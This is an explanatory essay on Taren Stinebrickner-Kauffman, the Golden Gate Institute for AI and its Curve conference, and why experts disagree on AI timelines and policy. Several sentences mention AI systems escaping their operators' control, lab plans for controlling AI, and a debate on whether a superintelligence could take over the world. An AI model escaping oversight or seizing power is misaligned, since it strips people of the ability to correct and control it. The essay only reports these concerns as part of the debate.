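# Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman on disputed AI timelines and dialogue between opposing camps

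## Who is Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, and what is on the public record?

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman is chief executive and one of three founders of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a San Francisco think tank that began work in 2025. The institute runs The Curve, an invitation-only annual conference in Berkeley, California, and publishes a newsletter called Second Thoughts. Its founders started it because well-informed people disagree, sometimes by decades, about how soon artificial intelligence will remake the economy and, in the founders' view, seldom talk to one another. Stinebrickner-Kauffman came to the subject from outside AI research, after about two decades in political campaigning, technology and nonprofit investment.

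### From corporate campaigns to AI consulting

In 2011 Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded SumOfUs, now called Ekō, a watchdog group that organizes consumers online to put pressure on companies. An official board biography, Consumer Reports' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, credits Ekō's campaigns with helping to change practices at Apple, Starbucks, Trader Joe's and Nestlé. It also credits its founder, who ran the group for six years, with pioneering tactics such as combining shareholder activism with digital campaigning. (Board biographies are generous by nature, and this one offers no measure of how much the campaigns contributed.)

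Stinebrickner-Kauffman's other work before AI was in politics and technology, including jobs at the progressive campaign group MoveOn.org, the AFL-CIO labor federation, the Alliance for Climate Protection and the petition site Change.org. From 2020 to 2022, Stinebrickner-Kauffman was president of New Media Ventures, a nonprofit venture capital firm that invests early in progressive organizations. Its investments include Vote.org, Swing Left and ActBlue Civics. A shorter profile, Hollyhock's *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, also lists a period as the firm's senior advisor, alongside a private practice advising on digital and political innovation. Stinebrickner-Kauffman has been on the board of Consumer Reports, the nonprofit best known for testing products, since 2020.

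Stinebrickner-Kauffman then started AI Impact Lab, a consultancy that helps nonprofits and "mission-driven" companies use generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). It offers clients studies of how AI might affect their field, assessments of where AI could save them effort, advice on choosing tools, and workshops. According to the company, the idea came when Stinebrickner-Kauffman was using ChatGPT to get past writer's block on a novel and saw what it might do for organizations with small staffs and little time.

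The same account contains the only link between the campaigning career and AI from a source close to Stinebrickner-Kauffman. It describes the founder as drawing on experience ranging from starting Ekō to investing in social-impact startups. I find this link thin, and other readers would too.

It is about helping charities adopt chatbots and does not discuss forecasting or policy. The company wrote it in the third person and credits Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as co-author. The text does not present the institute as a continuation of the fight with large companies, so it is not evidence of such a connection.

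### What the institute is

The institute's other founders are Steve Newman and Rachel Weinberg. Newman is a programmer who co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs, and was already writing an AI newsletter called Am I Stronger Yet? Weinberg founded and ran the first Curve conference in November 2024, before the institute existed. Newman announced the institute in 2025 in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, the first post under the newsletter's new name, Second Thoughts. By May 15 of that year, civictech.guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), an entry in a directory of civic technology projects, listed all three as founders. Newman is chairman and president, Stinebrickner-Kauffman is chief executive, and Weinberg is director of events, though the conference has since gained its own director.

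The institute does two kinds of work. The first is convening, which means holding events designed to produce discussion across groups. According to Newman, the staff pick a topic, select the group, prepare in advance so that they can steer the discussion toward a goal, and publish the results when they can. An early product was a post on the human activities that AI systems still did badly. The second is what the institute calls "accessible analysis", which means explaining ideas that circulate among AI specialists to outsiders, including where the specialists agree and disagree. The two activities are meant to help each other, since the people at the events are best placed to correct the write-ups. Newman says Second Thoughts got its name because it will not be first with any news.

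The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists four focus areas and frames them almost entirely as questions:

- Timelines and capabilities: how quickly will AI advance?
- Economic impacts: how quickly will people and firms adopt it, what will that do to the economy, and how can the benefits spread widely?
- Democracy and governance: how must democratic and other key institutions adapt?
- Realizing benefits: what would unlock the useful applications?

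The institute also avoids endorsing particular policies. When it published a guest essay by Leicht on the politics of AI, in *A Coalition For The Future*, the editors said in a note that they were not endorsing specific proposals.

The institute is neutral about dates and remedies, but it does take the position that AI will bring very large changes. Its mission statement opens with the unhedged prediction that AI "will transform the world at an unprecedented pace". This matters for how to read everything it publishes about disagreement, because the range of opinion it sets out to reconcile excludes the view that AI will fizzle, and views close to it.

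### The vocabulary of the dispute

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a specific level of ability or have a specific effect on the world. These forecasts depend a good deal on which level or effect the forecaster chooses.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of an industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, as AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, and this affects the predicted dates. A forecaster who requires only that a system handle most office tasks will name an earlier year than one who also requires it to learn an unfamiliar profession from scratch. Superintelligence is more advanced still, far exceeding the best humans in nearly every field.

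These milestones may arrive at different times. If hospitals, courts and builders took many years to make much use of AGI after a laboratory built it, AGI would come well before transformative AI. The institute's list is consistent with this possibility, since it has separate questions about the speed of development and the speed of adoption.

How long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. People who expect this process to run quickly will predict that superintelligence will soon follow AGI, while those who think it will stall, because computing power runs short or experiments take too long, can expect AGI soon and still think superintelligence is far off.

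As for the people, three labels recur:

- A skeptic doubts that AI will soon become transformative, or that claims about it are well founded.
- A safety researcher works on preventing severe harm from advanced AI.
- An accelerationist wants AI developed faster and with few restrictions.

The label "skeptic" describes a belief about the technology, "safety researcher" a line of work and "accelerationist" a policy preference, so two of them can apply to the same person. A skeptic about superintelligence may well be an accelerationist, reasoning that a technology with ordinary risks needs only ordinary rules.

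Many people fit none of these three groups. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies where others see two opposing sides. The picture at the top of the guide includes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, the White House adviser David Sacks and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, who would not fit easily into three groups. The conference has a narrower range of views. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the page for the October 2026 event, participants share an expectation that AI will be transformative, so the skeptics who attend presumably doubt how soon that will happen more than whether it will.

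### Who is speaking in each source

Stinebrickner-Kauffman is chief executive of an organization that publishes a lot about AI timelines. Very little of the public record is in Stinebrickner-Kauffman's own words, and it does not support treating the organization's publications as the chief executive's own statements.

The only recent public appearance with a published account is Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview of Joe Allen, transhumanism editor at Bannon's *War Room*, at The Curve in October 2025. The account is *What I Saw Around The Curve*, a guest post by Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser describes Allen as strongly opposed to surveillance and transhumanism (using technology to overcome human biological limits), and as largely anti-AI, from a somewhat apocalyptic Christian standpoint. The session was the most crowded of the conference, which Pariser attributes partly to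 Allen's moral and spiritual tone, something few other speakers attempted.

Pariser does not report any question that Stinebrickner-Kauffman asked. Allen's paragraph about the weekend, which the institute printed in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, does not mention the interview. The institute put videos of the recorded talks online that autumn, but some sessions were off the record, and no recording or transcript of this one has been found. A transcript would be of limited help anyway, since an interviewer's questions are poor evidence of the interviewer's opinions. Allen was again on the speaker list for 2026, but Stinebrickner-Kauffman was not, at least while the institute was still promising more names.

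In the founding essay, Newman told subscribers that they would be "seeing Taren and Rachel writing here as well", but no post under Stinebrickner-Kauffman's byline has surfaced. Nor has any podcast or press interview about AI, or a personal forecast of when AGI or anything like it will arrive. Any of these may exist. The closest thing to a signed statement is an unnamed profile on the newsletter's "about" page, which lists the writer's job as chief executive of the institute and former founder of AI Impact Lab. It begins "Helping society navigate the AI transition", which implies that a transition is under way but not how fast it is happening.

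The next closest source is AI Impact Lab's undated website. Its founder presumably approved the text, even where Claude helped to draft it, but its claims are about tools that clients could already buy. The home page describes chatbots as fast becoming indispensable to business and reprints a line from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci saying that generative AI will soon transform many occupations. Choosing that line suggests some sympathy with it, but it is far from a view on superintelligence, and a consultancy that sells AI training has an obvious reason to quote it.

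Newman's founding essay is harder to attribute. Newman writes in the first person and closes by thanking "Taren and Rachel for being my collaborators in writing this post", but does not specify who contributed which sentences. The essay uses "I" for Newman's own 40 years in technology and exasperation at expert forecasts of 3 years and of 30, and "we" for plans for the conference, the smaller events, and the kind of analysis the newsletter would publish. It seems fair to assume that Stinebrickner-Kauffman, as a co-founder who worked on the text, agreed with the plans, but crediting Stinebrickner-Kauffman with Newman's reading of the forecasts would be a guess.

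The institute's unsigned texts, including the mission statement and the conference pages, rank below that. A chief executive is responsible for everything on an organization's website, but anyone on the staff could have drafted these texts. They are good evidence of what the institute wants to be known for. Guest posts in the institute's newsletter, such as Pariser's and Leicht's, express only the views of the people who signed them.

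The unsigned texts can at least be compared over time. Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), the announcement of that year's conference, framed the event's purpose as a question about getting the best outcomes from "advanced AI". It also included the question of when, "if ever", to expect superintelligence. The 2026 version uses "transformative AI" instead and replaces the superintelligence question with a more general one about how capabilities will progress. This may just be an edit to event copy. If it reflects a change of mind at the institute, nobody there has said so under their own name.

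## Why do experts disagree about AI timelines, and what should policy prepare for meanwhile?

Newman's founding essay for Second Thoughts gives the institute's fullest answer to why experts disagree. Newman argues that AI is moving too fast for experts to reach a consensus before the facts change, and that laypeople cannot keep up at all. The important questions also draw on so many fields that nobody is an expert in everything a good forecast needs. Specialists spend most of their time with people who share their viewpoint, incentives and training, and too little information passes between these groups. As a result, experts talk past one another, and the politicians, executives and charities who depend on them have to guess whom to believe.

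According to the mission statement of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, industry leaders, safety researchers, policymakers and academics work in parallel with too few chances to talk candidly. Stinebrickner-Kauffman has not publicly offered a separate explanation for the disagreement.

The speed and breadth of AI development would confuse people even if experts all talked to each other daily. A good newsletter can help outsiders with both. The case for holding events depends much more on the claim that experts are in separate groups, so that claim is the most worth testing.

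### Three years or thirty

Newman's example comes from the spring of 2025, when two conflicting forecasts appeared at almost the same time. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, had superintelligence arriving in as little as three years. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whose 2021 forecast of AI progress had held up well, and its co-authors included Eli Lifland, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, meanwhile, released an interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI, titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman thought both teams were well qualified and could not work out how their forecasts related to each other.

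The experts were forecasting different things, but correcting for this makes the disagreement bigger, since anyone who expects superintelligence in three years must expect AGI at least as soon. Newman's summary of the puzzle, whether "transformative AI" is 3 years away or 30, hides this by using one term for both AGI and superintelligence.

The figure of three years also makes the AI 2027 team sound more confident than it was. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. (A forecaster's median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.) By the time they published, their forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo has since written that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027, in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays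 timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, one of the scenario's first milestones, was 2030, according to a later update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. So Newman was comparing the title of a podcast episode with a scenario that the team considered plausible but a bit early.

What AI can do in a laboratory also differs from what it does to the economy. Erdil has given a similar figure, 30 to 35 years or more, for AI that drives substantial economic growth. Pariser reports from the 2025 Curve conference that even the AI 2027 team was not confident AI would contribute 1% of GDP by 2028.

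In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, distinguishes two gaps. The superhuman gap begins when AI can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and ends when it clearly surpasses the most brilliant people in nine out of ten fields. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. His median is longer for the diffusion gap, the time society needs to put human-level AI to use. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before the economy has finished absorbing human-level AI. If he is right, a short timeline for AI capabilities in the laboratory and a much longer one for their economic effects can both be correct.

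### What they actually disagree about

This still leaves a lot of disagreement, most of it about how AI progress works.

The biggest dispute is over recursive self-improvement. The AI 2027 team expects it to start with an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Faster coding would speed up research and lead to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. The team expects research to then speed up again, with AI soon matching top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and reaching superintelligence shortly after.

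People with long timelines tend to expect some obstacle to slow AI progress. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a listener's guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes Erdil's long timelines to his view that agency, the ability to pursue goals over time in the world, is much harder to build than specialized intelligence. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued at The Curve that AI abilities may stay "jagged", so that a system can do one task and fail at another that looks equally hard. According to Pariser's account of the talk, Toner's reasons included that some work is hard to check, that it is hard to give a chatbot all the context a task requires, and that some apparently mental tasks, such as choosing an event venue, also need a body.

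The gap between clean and messy work was still unresolved in August 2026, when Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours listed it among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. His episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, covers the best attempts to measure it, including simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

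Experts also disagree about how quickly people will adopt AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that adoption will be slow, which they set out first in an essay and now in a newsletter, both called AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to earlier technologies, whose effects depended on how quickly people and institutions changed their habits. On this view, a better model does not produce a proportionally faster transformation, because people are slow to learn to organize work around a tool even when they can get access to it instantly. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes a speaker who applies the idea to business software and predicts that rethinking what such software is for will take decades, largely regardless of how fast AI improves.

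Pariser came away from the conference thinking that Narayanan and Kapoor expect faster change than most people who do not follow AI closely, though their view is easily mistaken for a forecast that AI itself will improve slowly. They disagree with the AI 2027 team mainly about recursive self-improvement, which they consider a long way off if it happens at all, and about how much ability alone matters once a system leaves the laboratory.

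### Would talking settle it?

Belonging to separate groups may not fully explain why experts disagree, since two colleagues at Epoch AI were some 20 years apart. Matthew Barnett put transformative AI 10 to 15 years away and Erdil put it 30 to 35 or more years away, though they presumably read much of the same research. They discussed the difference on a podcast for about four hours, which clarified that the dispute was mainly about how to interpret AI's uneven progress across different abilities. These figures come from the forum summary, whose writer had not listened to the recording and could not vouch for them.

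Conversation cannot settle this disagreement, and new data may not either. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that rival assumptions about the automation of AI research may survive new evidence. If AI took over most of the coding at a leading company, for example, someone who expects recursive self-improvement would call this the first stage. Someone who expects bottlenecks would reply that coding was always the easy part, and that the remaining human work will now set the pace. Both would have predicted the result, so neither would have a reason to change their mind.

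The AI Futures Project had a version of this problem in its own forecasting. Its earlier model relied on "time horizons", which the evaluation group METR uses to measure how long a task AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. In August 2026, the team wrote that the trend is public, but people strongly disagree about how sharply it will bend upward, which leads to vastly different predictions. It was also unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

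The team now prefers to measure "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so that:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Those guesses imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until around May 2028.

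Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. If the uplift is 4 and the other inputs stay the same, the formula predicts the automated coder in about September 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is the spring of 2030. People who agree that the trend is exponential can therefore still differ by two and a half years because of this one input. The formula cannot settle a disagreement with someone who expects the doubling to stop.

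Still, changing the measure helped. Uplift has a more natural endpoint than time horizons do. The team was surprised that both measures, and a third method based on company revenue, gave similar dates. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have unconsciously steered toward their existing views.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts by several years within a single year. Its December 2025 update moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, the Irish Examiner reported. By April the team was moving its forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.

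Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Every forecaster on the team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

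A lot depends on METR's number, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, the five-month lead would presumably shrink or disappear. The team published quickly and said its modeling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Patel announced a change of mind three days later, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Erdil was less persuaded and explained why in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Patel published on November 27. In June, a broader panel from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave much later dates in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines".

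| Who, and when in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, November | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
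| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April and May | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April and May | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

These dates are closer together than they look. The panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years after AI had taken over AI research. The panel also answered in the spring, before METR's estimate and the run of results in mathematics that did much to persuade Patel. However, its medians exclude the possibility that the milestone does not arrive this century, and including it would make them later.

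Erdil's forecast has also moved, from thirty years in the 2025 interview (2055) to a current median of 2040 for full automation. The milestones may not match exactly, but this looks like a shift of more than a decade in about a year and a half. It is some evidence against the gloomier reading of CSET's argument, since people with long timelines do respond to events. Their forecasts still differ from those of the AI 2027 team, which saw the same events.

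Patel's case does not fit Newman's diagnosis well. Few people have spent more time talking to both camps, and Patel hosted the interview that Newman found so hard to reconcile with AI 2027. Yet earlier in 2026 Patel still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason Patel's view changed was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Years of conversation may well have helped Patel see what those results implied, but conversation alone had not been enough to change Patel's view.

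### Policy without an agreed date

Newman's essay also has to stand in for any statement by Stinebrickner-Kauffman on policy. Newman fears two opposite mistakes. Unnecessary restrictions could deprive the world of better health care, a stronger economy and a personal tutor for every child. Doing too little could let AI disrupt labor markets, enable a wave of bioterrorism and give governments powers of surveillance beyond anything in Orwell. Newman thinks confusion among experts makes both mistakes more likely and has already led to at least one bad decision, the failure to act on "basic transparency measures".

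Newman does not define these measures, but in AI policy the phrase usually means requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Calling the lack of them a bad decision comes close to recommending them, which is slightly at odds with the editors' note on Leicht's essay that the institute was not endorsing specific proposals. But the recommendation is mild and suits an organization with no official date for AGI. A disclosure rule would give governments information they will badly want if AGI is three years away, and would only create some paperwork for companies if it is 30 years away.

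*Radical Optionality* develops the same idea into a program. It argues that governments can prepare to regulate, rather than having to choose between regulating now and doing nothing. It proposes that they build strong regulatory institutions, give them flexible powers and make sure they get the information they need, all at negligible cost to AI companies. By contrast, it faults the precautionary principle for offering little guidance on what exactly to regulate. The program's weak point is that building a competent agency usually takes years, and if the AI 2027 team is right about 2027, governments don't have most of that time.

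The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether anyone needs to settle the date before planning. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord notes that nearly everyone's forecasts have shortened. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. People with long timelines used to see no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, but many now say 10 or 20. The disagreement persists, and Ord objects to treating it as a contest in which onlookers pick a winner, proposing instead to plan across a broad range of dates. Newman complains of having to decide which experts to believe, and for many purposes Ord's advice would make that decision unnecessary. A government that took both 2028 and 2045 seriously could draw up emergency powers and also train specialists who would not be ready for a decade.

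A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still concentrate on the early dates, because fewer people are working on them and plans for the near future are easier to get right when less will have changed. The commenter also expects advanced AI to be more dangerous if it arrives soon, which would make work on that case more valuable, but grants that this depends on one's view of the risks. This argument is compatible with a broad forecast because it is about where an extra hour of work does the most good, and that question is different for one researcher than for a whole government.

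Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, and that they should work on solutions rather than debate timelines. Elmore's solution is an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed. Elmore accepts that a good forecast can guide a person's work or win over the public, but argues that most changes to a forecast do not affect what anyone should do, and that a plan that depends on each change is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Elmore suspects that people discuss timelines so often partly because it feels like a game.

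Elmore is right that a strong policy should still make sense when forecasts change, as the AI 2027 team's past year shows. A pause meets that test only for people who already believe the danger is great, since the date hardly matters to them. Someone closer to Narayanan and Kapoor would see an indefinite pause as giving up the medicines and tutors on Newman's list, possibly for decades, to prevent something that may not happen. Disclosure rules also meet Elmore's test, and they sacrifice much less if the danger turns out to be small. But if the danger is as near as Elmore believes, they would mostly inform people about it without preventing it.

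## Why bring the opposing camps together, and does it work?

Both the AI 2027 team and their best-known critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, think AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025 that grew out of a workshop and conversations at The Curve. The essay is the strongest evidence so far that bringing opposing camps together can be productive.

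### The case for meeting

Stinebrickner-Kauffman has not published an argument for convenings, so the arguments here come from the institute and from participants. The institute makes its case with the story of the blind men and the elephant, which Second Thoughts used in the 2025 invitation to The Curve. Each group knows its own part of AI, and nobody knows the whole. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, quotes Newman making the same point at the start of the latest conference. Newman said it was becoming impossible for any one person to make sense of developments, but "Fortunately, we have more than one person here."

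Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, that people with different worldviews misread each other in writing. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe the AI 2027 team asking them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and treats the lack of a concrete scenario as a flaw in Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They reply that detailed scenarios are meaningful only for people who already share the AI 2027 worldview.

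Scott Alexander's long written response to their essay had a similar problem. The cruxes Alexander identified were quite different from the ones they would have chosen, and they declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past Alexander in turn. They prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. In a live conversation, each side can immediately find out what the other means. Participants can also ask stupid questions because they know the conversation will be edited before it becomes public.

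Newman's method for the institute's smaller events, which are much more structured than The Curve, is to pick a topic, select the group, prepare, steer the discussion and publish what you can. This suits the problem because a narrow topic makes it harder to retreat into generalities about AI, and a facilitator who has read both sides can notice when they are using the same word to mean different things.

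### How The Curve works

The first Curve, in November 2024, brought 220 people to Berkeley. OODA Loop's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which reprints part of a journalist's account, lists some of the questions they discussed, including whether AI is an existential threat and whether to slow down or speed up its development. The organizers planned for 250 people in 2025 and got about 350. The third edition, on October 2–4, 2026, again drew a few hundred.

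The conference runs two and a half days at Lighthaven, a cluster of houses where many session rooms are the size of a living room. The organizers encourage people to skip sessions and talk to each other, and they provide a roster to help attendees find the people they most need to meet. The sessions are mostly workshops, debates and interviews. Most talks lead into office hours, when attendees can continue the argument with the speaker. Individual tickets in 2026 cost between $450 and $1,200, depending on the purchase date, though the Golden Gate Institute for AI offered discounts and occasionally travel money to people who could not afford one.

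Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to identify the speaker or any other participant. The rule is meant to let speakers go beyond their public positions.

This has a drawback, as the 2026 conference showed. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported hearing multiple speakers say that it may be necessary to limit how intelligent future AI systems can become. Depending on how far the labs went, that could amount to a ban on superintelligence. Newton considered the apparent agreement newsworthy but could not name the speakers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether they were lab executives, who would be saying something remarkable about their own products, or campaigners repeating a position they have held for years.

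Still, people seem to speak frankly at The Curve, in and out of sessions. A friend at a major lab told Pariser that the labs all have a plan for controlling AI over the next 14 months, but that nobody has a reasonable plan for what comes after. That is useful to know, and a lab would probably not say it publicly.

### The Joe Allen interview

Stinebrickner-Kauffman's own session in October 2025 featured Joe Allen, the populist-right critic from Bannon's *War Room*, who comes from well outside the usual AI debate. Allen drew the biggest crowd of the weekend. The topic was apparently how the MAGA movement sees AI. Without a recording or transcript, the best guide to what Allen probably said is what Allen was saying elsewhere.

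Seven weeks earlier, Allen had recorded a long conversation with the writer Robert Wright for Nonzero (2025). The topics included transhumanism, how the pandemic set off a backlash against technology in the MAGA movement, the conservative case for regulating AI, and whether fear of China should outweigh fear of AI. One segment is titled "Joe the 'Christ-loving pagan'", which doesn't quite fit Pariser's description of Allen's standpoint as apocalyptic Christian.

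Allen has since sharpened the message for a friendlier audience. Smith (2026) reported in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that Allen spoke to a hard-right crowd in Dallas in September 2026 and described a data center as an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. Few people at Lighthaven would put it that way, but many safety researchers also worry about AI systems escaping their operators' control.

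Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark left the 2025 conference thinking that the hard right and the Bay Area's alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, could form a political coalition. He told Second Thoughts that both groups fear AI could badly damage society and want companies to deploy it with great care.

Such a coalition might not last, because its members might support the same bill this year but want very different futures. Allen opposes using technology to transcend human limits, while some safety researchers would welcome superintelligence if someone could make it safe. Helen Toner heard that same weekend from a well-known researcher who was growing more optimistic about a way to build safe superintelligent systems.

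The interview does not reveal what Stinebrickner-Kauffman thinks about any of this, but it suggests that Stinebrickner-Kauffman considered Allen worth hearing by an audience that included many people building the technology Allen opposes. Allen called The Curve "an incubator for ideological mutants", but also said that something about the mood made learning irresistible.

### What Kapoor and Kokotajlo agreed on

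Another session that weekend paired Kapoor with Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, to discuss where they agreed. According to Pariser, both thought AI might advance rapidly in the short term. They thought the coding tasks AI could handle on its own might quadruple in size within a year, and that revenue would keep growing exponentially in 2026, perhaps reaching $60–70 billion a year. They did not agree about recursive self-improvement.

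A rough check suggests the coding prediction was about right, or slightly cautious. A few days after the conference, Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve* gave METR's highest time horizon for any model as 2 hours 15 minutes, and four times that is nine hours. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The revenue prediction is harder to check because Pariser's account does not specify whose revenue they meant.

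The two camps had already found that they agreed on much about the near term. In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of the joint essay, and the other authors rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

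The Asterisk essay lists 11 points of agreement. The most useful are about "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. This reduces much of the clash between their worldviews to the question of whether strong AGI is coming soon.

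Even so, the two sides do not share a crux. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes recursive self-improvement as the team's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The team expected it to happen within two to ten years. But *AI as Normal Technology* says that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor. They think the main limits on AI lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

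Some of what the two camps agreed on has also aged badly. They expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI's results in 2026 already make that look wrong. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 authors only barely accepted this at the time, and they now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The essay came out when their forecast timelines were close to their longest.

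The policy points have held up better because they depend less on dates. Both sides want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and neither would let current AI systems run critical infrastructure on their own.

### Who is in the room

Much of the praise for The Curve comes from people the organizers asked. After the 2025 conference, Second Thoughts asked a few of the 350 attendees for their reflections. Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was struck by how much the groups had to learn from each other and how low the barriers were. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, heard dozens of ideas that the union hoped to use in its training and policy work. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, noticed that pessimists want transparency to catch dangers early, while optimists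 want it because it builds trust.

These benefits are real, and Weingarten's is quite specific, but none of the contributors reported changing their mind about when transformative AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be.

The more independent accounts also come from people connected in some way to the event. Newton was on the 2026 speaker list, the institute published both of Pariser's articles, and *Transformer*'s editor, Shakeel Hashim, moderated the closing talk in 2025. No comparable account has surfaced from anyone who declined to attend.

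The 2025 invitation said that all attendees would "expect AI to be a transformative technology", but this did not exclude every doubter. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for large language models, as well as Kapoor and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. In 2025, Lee debated the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and argued that a superintelligence could not take over the world through intelligence alone.

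But most attendees at the 2025 conference expected AI to bring enormous change. Dozens of people placed pins on a board to show how big a change they expected. An 8 meant something like the car, electricity or the internet, and a 10 meant something like the rise of the human species. Most chose 10. The only pin at 8 was an example placed by the person running the board.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which would be an 8. They say their view could seem skeptical only in the Silicon Valley bubble, but Kapoor was one of the skeptics at The Curve.

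Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gave the role of skeptic to a different kind of critic in *AI Triad*, an hour-long discussion in November 2025 that also included an accelerationist and a "safetyist". It used "skeptic" for people who reject both salvation and doomsday stories and worry that AI will make existing inequalities worse. Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, was the panelist who most clearly fit that description. An hour is too short to find many cruxes, but the panel included a position that The Curve's entry criterion could easily exclude. Kak is not on The Curve's published lists of participants, though those lists are incomplete.

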